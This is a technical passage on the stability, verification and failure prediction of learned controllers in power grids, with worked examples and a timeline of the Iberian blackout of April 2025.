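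| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inverter | 0.010 | −0.014 | 0.016 | −0.019 | 0.022 | −0.026 | 0.030 | −0.035 |
| Second inverter | 0.020 | −0.022 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.036 | −0.042 | 0.049 | −0.057 |

In the first step, the two corrections together move the second voltage by 6 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.042, more than twice the error of 0.02. If voltages are allowed to differ from the reference by up to 5 per cent, a runtime check would accept six actions in a row while the oscillation grew.

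### The limit on the gain

An eigenvector of $X$ is a pattern of errors that $X$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. For such a pattern,

$$(I - kX)\,e = (1 - k\lambda)\,e.$$

Because $X$ is symmetric, any pair of errors is a sum of two eigenvectors. The errors therefore die out from every starting point only if both factors $1 - k\lambda$ lie between −1 and 1. Both eigenvalues are positive, so this requires $k\lambda < 2$, and the largest eigenvalue sets the limit:

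$$0 < k < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(X)}.$$

Solving $(0.2 - \lambda)(0.3 - \lambda) - 0.01 = 0$ gives eigenvalues of about 0.138 and 0.362, so the gain must stay below about 5.5. At $k = 6$ the factors are 0.17 and −1.17. The error grows when both voltages are too high or both are too low, because the corrections then add up.

The limit falls as more inverters join, so a new solar installation can destabilise a feeder even if its controller works correctly. Suppose each inverter has an effect of 0.3 on its own voltage and 0.1 on every other inverter's. With $n$ inverters the largest eigenvalue is $0.2 + 0.1n$, so the limit is 6.7 for one inverter, 5 for two and 1.7 for ten.

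### Lyapunov functions

When every inverter has a fixed gain, eigenvalues show whether the network is stable. A neural policy may respond weakly to small errors and strongly to large ones, so it has no single gain. Engineers instead look for a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that is zero when the network has settled and positive otherwise, and try to prove that it falls at every step. Similarly, we can tell that a marble in a bowl will end up at the bottom without calculating its path, because friction keeps lowering its energy. The max-pressure proof used the sum of squared queues in a similar way.

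For the two inverters, a suitable function is

$$V(e) = e^{\top} X^{-1} e = 6e_1^2 - 4e_1e_2 + 4e_2^2.$$

For the starting errors in the table, $V$ is 0.0014. At a gain of 5 it falls to 0.0009 and then to 0.0006, while at a gain of 6 it rises to 0.0019 and then to 0.0026. A simulation can show whether $V$ falls only for the starting points tried, whereas a proof that it falls covers all starting points, or all those within a stated region.

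### Learned policies for voltage

Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, build this condition into the neural network. Each inverter's policy must give zero correction at zero error, increase with the error, and have a slope below a bound $k_i$. The bounds have to satisfy a matrix version of the gain limit, $\operatorname{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$, which for the two inverters means

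$$(12 - k_1)(8 - k_2) > 16, \qquad k_1 < 12, \quad k_2 < 8.$$

The bounds need not be equal. If the second inverter's bound is 4.7, the first inverter's can be 7.1. Cui and colleagues choose the bounds to give the policies as much freedom as possible.

In the network that satisfies these rules, each unit outputs zero until the error passes a threshold, and then its output rises in a straight line. The slope of the policy at any error is the sum of the weights of the units that have switched on. If the weights are 2, 1.5 and −1, for example, the slope is 2 for small errors, then 3.5, then 2.5. The training program keeps every such sum between zero and $k_i$, so the policy meets the condition however training changes the weights.

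On a simulated network of 33 connection points, the average penalty for voltage errors and control effort was 0.44 for the best linear controllers, 0.38 for neural policies with one common slope bound, and 0.36 for neural policies with separate bounds. Cui and colleagues also trained policies without the stability condition. The penalty for these policies settled down during training too, but in use the voltages oscillated widely, which the training curve alone would not have shown.

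The guarantee depends on a linear voltage model with a known $X$, which Cui and colleagues argue operators can estimate from smart-meter data. It is also local, so it covers only errors near zero. The model limits how much reactive power can change in one step but not the total, whereas the inverter in the earlier example could absorb at most 0.63.

Shi, Qu and colleagues developed stability-constrained reinforcement learning for the same task in 2022. According to *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), early neural controllers of this type needed smooth policies and left out limits on reactive power. Later work removed the need for smooth policies and included the limits.

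Yuan and colleagues themselves let an inverter use its neighbours' voltages as well as its own. They require only that the responses $\phi_i$ satisfy a condition added up over the whole network:

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(v) - \phi_i(v')\bigr)(v_i - v_i') \le 0 \quad \text{for all voltages } v, v'.$$

If only one inverter's voltage rises, that inverter must still lower its reactive power or leave it unchanged. But when several voltages change at once, its neighbours' voltages may push it in the "wrong" direction, as long as the others make up for it. Here $\phi_i$ is a target for reactive power within the inverter's limits, and at each step the inverter moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards it. The proof requires

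$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\; \frac{2}{1 + L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ is the steepest response and $\lVert X\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X$. With $L = 6$ and the two-inverter matrix, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.35, so each inverter moves about a third of the way to its target at each step. Yuan and colleagues trained their networks by supervised learning, to imitate optimal power flow, and tested them in simulation with data from a university campus grid. The stability condition itself does not depend on the training method.

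Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, let each inverter adjust its own gain while it operates. Because $X$ is symmetric, an inverter can calculate from its own voltage record how a change in its gain would affect a cost for the whole network. In the shortest version it multiplies two successive errors. If both have the same sign, the correction was too weak and the gain should rise. If the sign has flipped, the inverters overshot and the gain should fall. (A second term in the cost discourages high gains.)

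The adjustment itself needs no communication or network model. But each gain has to stay within preset bounds that leave a stability margin, and someone has to know enough about $X$ to set them. The calculation is exact only if solar output and demand stay constant while the inverter records its voltages.

### Learned policies for frequency

Frequency control allows a guarantee that depends much less on the network. The model is the swing equation, which describes how a generator at connection point $i$ speeds up or slows down:

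$$M_i\,\dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\,\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the deviation from nominal frequency, $M_i$ the inertia, $p_i$ the net power fed in, $D_i$ the natural damping and $u_i$ the inverter's response. The sum is the power flowing to neighbouring points, which depends on differences between the voltage angles $\theta$.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) uses a Lyapunov function that adds the kinetic energy of the machines to the energy stored in the angle differences, plus a small correction. If $u_i$ increases with $\omega_i$, the inverter removes power when the frequency is too high and adds power when it is too low, which works like extra friction. The policy only has to increase and pass through zero, with no bound on its slope. The proof holds for any topology with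 a feasible equilibrium.

On a simulated grid with 39 connection points and ten generators, the learned policies scored about 11 per cent lower than the best linear droop control on a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort. Policies trained without the condition again reached a steady training loss and then oscillated in operation. Cui and colleagues ran these tests with a more detailed generator model than the proof uses, which is useful evidence because the proof assumes constant voltages and lines that lose no power.

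The proof also assumes that the angles at connected points differ by less than 90 degrees. Cui and colleagues say the grid settles from any starting point in that region. This claim seems too strong, because a large enough frequency deviation could carry the angle differences past 90 degrees before the damping stops them. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the same type of increasing policy to an error accumulated over time instead.

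### When the grid changes or the linear model is wrong

Operators often reconfigure distribution networks, which changes $X$ in voltage control. Suppose the two inverters run at a gain of 5, which is within their limit. The operator then supplies them through a longer shared line, with a reactance of 0.3 instead of 0.1. This lengthens both paths and raises the entries of $X$ to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is now 0.754, so the limit falls to 2.7. At a gain of 5, one pattern of errors grows by a factor of almost 2.8 at every step.

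One remedy is to calculate the limit for every configuration the operator may use and set the gains for the lowest limit, but the inverters then respond more slowly in normal operation. The operator can instead send new gains before each reconfiguration, but an inverter that misses the message may make the feeder unstable. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still lists topology changes and unfamiliar operating conditions as open problems for learned voltage control.

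Errors in the network data have a similar effect. If all reactances are 20 per cent higher than recorded, the limit is 4.6 instead of 5.5, so a gain of 5 is again too high.

The linear model also leaves out losses in the lines. Yuan and colleagues point out that stability in the linear model still implies stability in the full model, but only near the equilibrium, and they don't specify how near. The operator therefore has to test large disturbances in a full simulation. *NEO-Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2025) replaces the linear model with a neural network trained on the real relationship between power and voltage. It regulated voltage better than linear methods on the 33-point network, but a stability proof would have to bound the learned model's errors.

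### When distant agents can be ignored

Stability does not mean that the agents perform well. An agent that observes only its neighbourhood may miss something farther away that affects its future reward. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, show when the loss is small. Let $Q_i$ be the expected future reward of agent $i$. If the situation changes only at agents more than $\kappa$ links away, the exponential decay property limits the change in $Q_i$ to

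$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

Each agent can then learn from data within $\kappa$ links. The method finds approximately stationary policies, with an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Stationary means that small changes to the policies would not improve the total reward. This is weaker than near-optimal, since a very different set of policies might do much better.

Decay is guaranteed when policies are local and each agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. An effect then travels at most one link per step, so discounting reduces its weight before it reaches distant agents. In this case $\rho$ equals the discount factor $\gamma$, and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward.

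For long-term control this guarantee is too weak to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\rho^{\kappa+1}$ drops below 1 per cent only at a distance of 459 links. Networks where disturbances die out quickly have a smaller $\rho$, and if it is halved to 0.495, seven links are enough. But a few links may still be too many for exact methods, because the data each agent needs grow with the number of combinations in its neighbourhood. On a square street grid where each junction has eight phases, a junction and its four neighbours have 32,768 joint actions, while all 13 junctions within two links have about 550 billion.

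Without discounting, agents' influence on each other is not guaranteed to decay with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) proves that it does in networks with sufficiently weak interactions and finds the same decay in many randomly generated examples, but the general problem remains intractable in the worst case. Later methods, such as the one in *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still rely on this decay.

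Road traffic fits the theory fairly well, but power grids do not, because currents and voltages respond across many links at once. In the ten-inverter example, each inverter affects the other nine equally, however many links separate them. Operators need to measure how influence falls with distance on their own grid before they limit what each agent observes.

### Verifying a neural network

Formal verification proves that a neural network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range, while testing can only try some of those inputs.

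Suppose a small policy receives $x$, the percentage by which the voltage exceeds its reference, and sets the reactive power to absorb at

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1).$$

The operator wants proof that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each unit's output separately. The first output lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2 − 0 = 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit.

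The verifier then splits the range at $x = 1$, where the second unit switches on. Below that point $y = x$, and above it $y = x - (x-1) = 1$, so $y$ is never more than 1. The network is a linear formula within each part, which a program can check exactly.

The slope bound is harder to check when a policy has more straight pieces. A small local policy with one input and a single layer of 20 such units is easy to check because it has at most 21 pieces. With many inputs, 20 units can have about a million on–off patterns, and 150 units can have about $10^{45}$. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most of these patterns without checking each one, so the size of policy they can handle depends on the input range and the property being checked as well as the number of units. According to *Graph Machine Learning*, formal guarantees of feasibility are still missing for grid controllers that use graph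 neural networks.

To prove something about the grid rather than just the policy's output, the verifier has to combine the policy with a model of power flow. Any error in that model carries over to the proof. Retraining changes the policy's weights, so the operator has to repeat the verification.

### When many companies use AI

The stability proofs assume that someone sets common rules for all controllers, but companies in an electricity market choose their own methods. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen as more companies adopt AI.

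The players are generating companies and load aggregators, which manage consumption for groups of customers. Each tries to increase its own payoff, and all lose when generation and consumption do not match. In each iteration the program disconnects some players at random and picks one player to act. If the selected player is disconnected, it keeps its previous strategy. Otherwise it usually chooses a profitable action, but sometimes a poor one.

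Players with AI can choose from all possible actions, while the others consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 generating companies and the same number of aggregators, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 iterations. Total welfare is at best near zero. With one or three adopters of each type, welfare rose steadily and ended at an average of about −15,000 or −16,000. With more adopters it rose faster, but more runs later fell towards a stable level near −4.5 million.

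Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the mistakes. A poor choice from the full range can be too large for the next players to correct, whereas a poor choice close to the present action does little harm. When they restricted the AI players to nearby actions too, welfare settled at about −970,000, which avoided the worst outcome but was far below the results with few adopters. They also tested AI that acted faster, lost its connection less often or chose the best action more reliably, and none of these changes caused a similar fall.

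We can infer little about learned controllers from this result, because none of the players learns. "AI" here means a wider choice of actions. The original model gives every player that choice, and when the researchers ran it, many runs fell to the same poor level. They could not fully reproduce that model's published results, and the working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper's model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so lower welfare does not mean a blackout.

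A defensible lesson from the simulations is that a regulator should consider limiting how far each company can change its output in one step, much as a gain limit restricts an inverter. RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the simulations cannot support that explanation because the simulated players do not try to interpret each other.

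### Delayed and lost messages

Delay lowers the gain at which controllers remain stable. If the two inverters act on measurements that are one step old, the errors follow $e_{t+1} = e_t - kX e_{t-1}$. For a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$, trying a solution that multiplies the error by $z$ at every step gives

$$z^2 - z + k\lambda = 0.$$

Both solutions have magnitude below 1 only if $k\lambda < 1$. One step of delay therefore halves the gain limit from 5.5 to 2.8, and a similar calculation for two steps gives 1.7. A gain of 5 is stable without delay, but with one step of delay the oscillation grows by about 35 per cent each step. Delay can come from the inverter's own measurements as well as from a communication network. The frequency proof does not account for delay, so in practice the steepness of the frequency response also needs a limit.

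Lost messages matter less for controllers that use only local measurements. If one inverter stops responding and holds its reactive power constant, its gain is effectively zero. The others still satisfy $\operatorname{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$, so they remain stable, although the voltage at the failed inverter may stay outside its limits.

Controllers that use their neighbours' voltages can lose their stability guarantee when a communication link fails. Suppose three inverters each respond with strength 1 to their own voltage and 0.9 to each of the other two. If the voltages change by 1, −1.4 and 1, the sum in Yuan and colleagues' condition, which must be negative, is −0.72. If the link between the first and third inverters fails and each treats the other's voltage as constant, the sum becomes +1.08. The stability proof then no longer applies, although the network may still be stable. The designer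 has to check the condition for each link that may fail, or have inverters switch to a local policy when messages are late.

Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that agents trained on local information should cope better with such failures than agents that depend on a central controller. For instance, a traffic signal can keep using its own detectors when a neighbour goes offline. This is plausible, but they don't present it as a measured result. They also point out that agents that learn without a central computer must communicate during training, and that limited bandwidth and delays can prevent them from learning to coordinate.

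| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage errors die out if the gain is below $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$ | Linear model, known $X$, equal fixed gains, no delay | Reconfiguration, reactive power limits |
| Learned local voltage policies are stable (Cui and colleagues) | Known $X$; increasing policies with bounded slopes | Large errors, total reactive power limits, delay |
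| Voltage policies that share data are stable (Yuan and colleagues) | Network-wide condition, small steps, intact communication | How large a disturbance the full model tolerates; lost links |
| Inverters can improve their own gains locally (Dong and Cui) | Linear model, steady solar output and demand, safe preset bounds | How to set the bounds after a reconfiguration |
| Learned frequency policies are stable (Cui and colleagues) | Increasing policies, no line losses, constant voltages, angle differences below 90 degrees | Severe disturbances, delay |
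| Agents can learn from nearby data with little error (Qu and colleagues) | Influence decays quickly with distance | Whether the policies are near-optimal or keep within operating limits |
| A verified policy keeps its output within a limit | Fixed weights, stated input range | Inputs outside the range, errors in the grid model, retraining |

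## Predicting failures of the network and of its controller

Failures of the learned controller and failures of the grid need separate predictions because they call for different responses. The controller may fail on a grid that a competent operator could easily keep running, for example because a maintenance outage has left the grid in a configuration that never came up in training. Switching to the fallback controller helps in that case. If the grid is heading for a blackout whatever its controller does, it needs redispatch, more reserves or, at worst, less load. An alarm that means only "failure likely" doesn't show the operator which of these responses to choose.

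### Would the grid survive the next fault?

Security assessment answers this question for a list of possible events. Contingency analysis, the simplest form, uses one power-flow calculation per event to find the line loadings and voltages after the grid has settled, but it doesn't show whether the grid will settle. In the first seconds after a fault, generators may fall out of step, or the voltage may briefly rise high enough for relays to disconnect a power station. Dynamic security assessment simulates those seconds in detail, which takes much longer.

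Machine learning can shorten the list. Engineers simulate thousands of combinations of operating state and fault in advance, label each one by whether the grid survived, and train a model to predict the label from measurements taken before the fault. The trained model takes only milliseconds per fault.

Suppose a list has 1,000 faults, ten of which would cause a blackout, and a full simulation of each takes five seconds. Simulating them all takes 83 minutes on one processor. If the model flags 60 faults, including all ten dangerous ones, simulating those 60 takes five minutes, about four of which are spent on the 50 false alarms. But if the model misses one of the ten, nobody simulates it, and the operator wrongly believes the grid is secure. Letting the model flag many harmless faults is therefore sensible.

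A learned model also inherits the errors of the simulator that labelled its data, and it may do worse on large grids. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* lists better predictions of overload risk on the 118-bus grid as future work.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, speed up the assessment without machine learning. For each event, they use a linear approximation of the grid's dynamics to calculate the voltage at every power station's overvoltage relay over the following second. They tried 185 events on four test grids. In detailed simulations, 55 of them caused further power stations to trip. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless events, and correctly certified 122 as safe. It ran 9 to 42 times faster than the simulations.

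These figures come from comparing one calculation with another on the same grid data, so they don't show how errors in the data would affect the results. Albustami and Taha did test the method with missing data. With voltage readings from the relays' own location and a small measurement error, it could still certify 110 events. With readings only from the transmission side of each power station's transformer, it was inconclusive for 98 per cent of the power stations.

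### Synchronised measurements and slowing recovery

Control rooms have traditionally received measurements every few seconds, and readings from different substations may be taken at slightly different moments. A phasor measurement unit takes tens of readings per second and stamps each with the time from a satellite clock. This lets operators compare voltage angles at distant places and observe oscillations between regions. An oscillation at 0.63 hertz repeats every 1.6 seconds, so readings four seconds apart cannot show its shape.

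These measurements may also show that a grid is losing stability. As a grid approaches some kinds of instability, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down. In the simplest model, $x_t$ is the deviation of a voltage from its usual value. A fraction $\varphi$ of the deviation remains after each step, and changes in load and wind add a random amount $\eta_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

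$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between successive readings, equals $\varphi$. The variance is $1.3\sigma^2$ when $\varphi$ is 0.5, $5.3\sigma^2$ when it is 0.9 and about $50\sigma^2$ when it is 0.99. So both measures rise as $\varphi$ approaches 1, the point at which deviations no longer die out. An operator can calculate both without a model of the grid.

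Gusty wind raises $\sigma^2$, and with it the variance, without making the grid less stable. The autocorrelation avoids this problem but takes time to estimate, because with $n$ readings its standard error is about $\sqrt{(1-\varphi^2)/n}$. At one reading per second and $\varphi$ near 0.9, a minute of data gives a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large to distinguish 0.90 from 0.95. Ten minutes of data reduce it to about 0.02, which is enough if the grid stays in the same state throughout.

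The usefulness of a warning sign also depends on which quantity is measured. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found slowing recovery in three small grid models, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. The variance of voltages at load connections was more reliable, including on a 39-bus test grid. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (2013) found that voltage variance was also a good warning sign of growing oscillations.

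*Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) cites simulations in which voltage variance and the autocorrelation of line currents were the most useful warning signs, while generator speeds and voltage angles were generally too weak a signal. Some places in the grid gave no clear sign. *Identifying Useful Statistical Indicators of Proximity to Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2014) therefore proposes using a grid model, with measurement noise included, to find the useful variables before relying on them. This makes the method partly dependent on a model, which the statistics were supposed to avoid.

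Slowing recovery from small disturbances warns only of a gradual loss of stability. It doesn't show that a relay is about to disconnect a power station, because the relay acts at a set voltage, however quickly disturbances die out. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) proposes slowing recovery as a warning that generators may fall out of step, and notes that in the Iberian blackout the voltage crossed a limit instead.

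### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 that day. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, investigated and found several interacting causes. Voltage in Spain rose quickly, and overvoltage relays disconnected power stations. Many of these had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), which summarises the panel's earlier factual report:

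| Time | Sign or event | Time left before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage varies significantly and briefly approaches the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts | 2 hours |
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 hertz, mainly in Spain and Portugal | 30 minutes |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.21 hertz between regions of Europe | 14 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Smaller generators begin to drop out; voltage below 420 kilovolts, no notable oscillation | 84 seconds |
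| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, losing 355 megawatts | 27 seconds |
| 12:33:16 | Power stations near Badajoz trip, losing 727 megawatts | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | Further trips begin in five provinces, losing 928 megawatts | 7 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses | 0 |

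The oscillations would have been a poor alarm for the blackout, although they were its most visible signs. EPRG (2026), an energy policy group at Cambridge, traces the first to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. An oscillation that a faulty device forces on the grid is weak evidence of how close the grid is to instability. The second was of a familiar kind, which occurred again on 1 May with no reported loss of generation, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank.

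The operators noticed both oscillations and damped them, but their response to this warning raised the voltage and made a different failure more likely. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes how they connected 11 lines in Spain and reduced exports to France. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so connecting more lines and sending less power through them both tend to raise the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the oscillations.

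Ordinary voltage readings gave little sign of the danger. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, well below the limit. But the relay measured the 220-kilovolt side, where a fixed transformer setting made the voltage higher relative to nominal. For example, 417.9 kilovolts is 1.045 times nominal, and a setting that adds 5.5 per cent would raise this to 1.10 times nominal on the 220-kilovolt side.

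Official incident criteria would not have made good alarm thresholds either. According to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the earlier oscillations met none of these criteria. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, but the criterion for a voltage violation requires more than 30 seconds.

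Spain's grid operator had assessed security that morning. A power station in Andalusia was unavailable, but the operator concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

By 12:32, a warning would have come too late for people to act on. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, their reactive power fell in proportion, so at a power factor of 0.98 they absorbed about 100 megavars less. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the final report, which concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic voltage control by generators, direct-current links and fast electronic devices could have limited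 the rise in voltage.

The automatic defence plans did not help either. They disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling, but removing load tends to raise the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, says the systems worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

A useful warning would have shown, before 12:32, that the grid could not withstand an ordinary change in solar output. Albustami and Taha simulated a similar situation on an artificial grid of 2,000 buses. A fall in renewable output led to a first trip after 15 seconds, and the affected area separated from the rest of the grid four seconds later. When the renewable plants controlled voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, none of them tripped.

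Their screening method flagged the fall in output before it happened, along with 45 of 73 other events. Because it flagged so many, the method can show that the grid is fragile, but not which event will make it collapse. An operator can still act on that warning, since connecting reactors or changing the plants' control mode doesn't require knowing what will happen next. But Albustami and Taha designed the test after the blackout, based on its mechanism, so the result doesn't prove that the method would have worked in Spain that morning.

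Statistical tests face the same difficulty. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) applied one to an hour of frequency readings from Freiburg, Germany. The test dated the blackout correctly and also found anomalies just before it, which the paper suggests might serve as an early warning. For that, the test would also have to find no such anomalies on ordinary days, and data from an hour that contains a blackout can't show whether it does.

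ENTSO-E's recommendations include better detection of oscillations. Enlit World reports that the panel also wants operators to set alarms for rapid changes in voltage and to keep enough fast reactive power in reserve. The reserve matters more in the last minute before a failure, when an alarm is of little use to human operators.

### Equipment that is about to fail

Equipment often deteriorates over days or months, which leaves time to respond. When a transformer overheats internally, its oil breaks down into gases that a sensor can detect. A railway switch that is dirty or badly adjusted takes longer to move, or its motor draws more current. Infrared sensors beside the track detect overheating axle bearings. A prediction model compares new readings with earlier ones from the same or similar equipment and estimates the chance of failure within, say, the next week.

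Successful maintenance makes a model that predicts failures hard to evaluate. If the model flags 100 switches and technicians repair them all, nobody finds out how many would have failed. Technicians therefore have to record the condition of each switch, so the railway can tell worn switches from false alarms.

A dispatching agent can act on a predicted failure before the equipment is repaired. Suppose a switch has a 4 per cent chance of jamming this evening, and a jam would cause 900 minutes of delay in total. The expected delay is 36 minutes, so routing trains around the switch is worthwhile if it adds only 20 minutes. On a power grid, the operator can treat a suspect transformer as already out of service and check whether the grid would survive any further loss.

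### Forty thousand failures of three agents

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) studied when grid controllers fail. They tested three agents on the 118-bus grid in Grid2Op. One took no action, one combined a learned policy with rules, and the third added a search for good overall topologies to the second agent's method. Each agent ran through 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. The agents failed in 39,635 of the 49,860 runs. The inactive agent failed in 99 per cent of its runs, and the other two failed in about 70 per cent of theirs.

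The researchers summarised the grid's state one step before each failure and had a clustering program sort the failures into five groups. The figures are percentages of each agent's failures:

| Main feature before failure | No action | Learned agent | Learned agent with topology search | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations reconfigured | 10 | 61 | 58 | 39 |
| Power lines disconnected | 56 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
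| Lower consumption | 26 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Higher flows on lines | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Much higher generation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These groups describe the grid before a failure, not necessarily the cause of the failure. Agents that reconfigure substations will often have done so before a failure, whether or not the switching caused it. In the largest group, the highest line loading averaged only 1.03 one step before the blackout, compared with 1.43 in the group with disconnected lines. An alarm triggered only by severe overloads would therefore miss many of the failures in the largest group.

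The controller did not cause all the failures. In 4,057 cases, a simulated opponent disconnected a line supplying an area that generated too little power of its own, and a cascade followed in fewer than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the test grid and suggest letting agents cut load. A model that learns to predict such failures learns about the grid and the opponent, and replacing the controller would not prevent them.

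The researchers collected 189,563 observations. Half came from moments of high line loading that the agent survived. The other half came in equal parts from one, three and five steps (5, 15 and 25 minutes) before a failure. The best of five models was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It identified the correct class out of four 82 per cent of the time and distinguished survival from failure 87 per cent of the time.

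The model's predictions were much less certain when made longer before a failure. Five minutes before a failure, it gave the correct class an average probability of 81 per cent. Twenty-five minutes before, it gave survival an average probability of 38 per cent. No model could reliably predict a failure that begins with a random attack ten minutes after the prediction.

Lehna and colleagues also tested the model on 6,036 observations from a separate set of competition scenarios, and the survive-or-fail accuracy was again 87 per cent. They call these data "out-of-distribution", but the data come from the same simulated grid. The test shows that the model works on new scenarios, but not whether it would still work after the operator adds a line or retrains the agent.

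Of the 30 most important inputs, 16 simply measured how long a particular line had been overloaded. Control rooms already have overload alarms, so a useful comparison would have been a rule such as "any line overloaded for two steps". The researchers compared only machine-learning models, so we can't tell how much the best one improves on such a rule.

AI4REALNET has continued this work. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the project had used graph neural networks to improve failure prediction and worked on estimating uncertainty with evidential networks and conformal prediction. Bessa writes in *AINETUS* that the alarm functions of the project's open-source platform include failure prediction, and that releases are planned for March and September 2026 and March 2027. Neither source gives accuracy figures, so the 2024 results remain the best available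 measure for this kind of predictor.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A neural network produces an answer for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. A separate detector can measure how unusual the input is. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training observations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together.

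Suppose two parallel lines each have an average loading of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their loadings have a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 0.7, $d^2$ is about 4. If one is at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, $d^2$ is 80. Each reading is only two standard deviations from its average in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs in the training data. A sensor may be faulty, or an unrecorded switching action may have changed the flows. If the data follow a normal distribution, a limit of 9.2 on $d^2$ would flag only 1 per cent of ordinary observations.

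A real observation has many more values, such as the 4,295 in Lehna and colleagues' work. If the designer tested each value separately with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about four would be flagged as out of range at an ordinary step. An unfamiliar input also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a sunny public holiday may produce record solar output that the grid handles easily. Familiar events can also cause failures, as the opponent's fatal line attack does despite being familiar from the training data. An unfamiliar input is still a reason to stop trusting the learned policy until someone has checked it, and the fallback controller can take over in the meantime.

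Evidential networks estimate uncertainty inside the model. Instead of a probability, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ outcomes, from which a program calculates

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k}(e_k+1).$$

With evidence of 90 for survival and 90 for failure, both probabilities are 50 per cent and the uncertainty $u$ is 0.01. With no evidence, both are still 50 per cent, but $u$ is 1. An ordinary classifier would output 50 per cent in both cases. However, the evidence also comes from a neural network, so it is not guaranteed to be low for an unfamiliar input.

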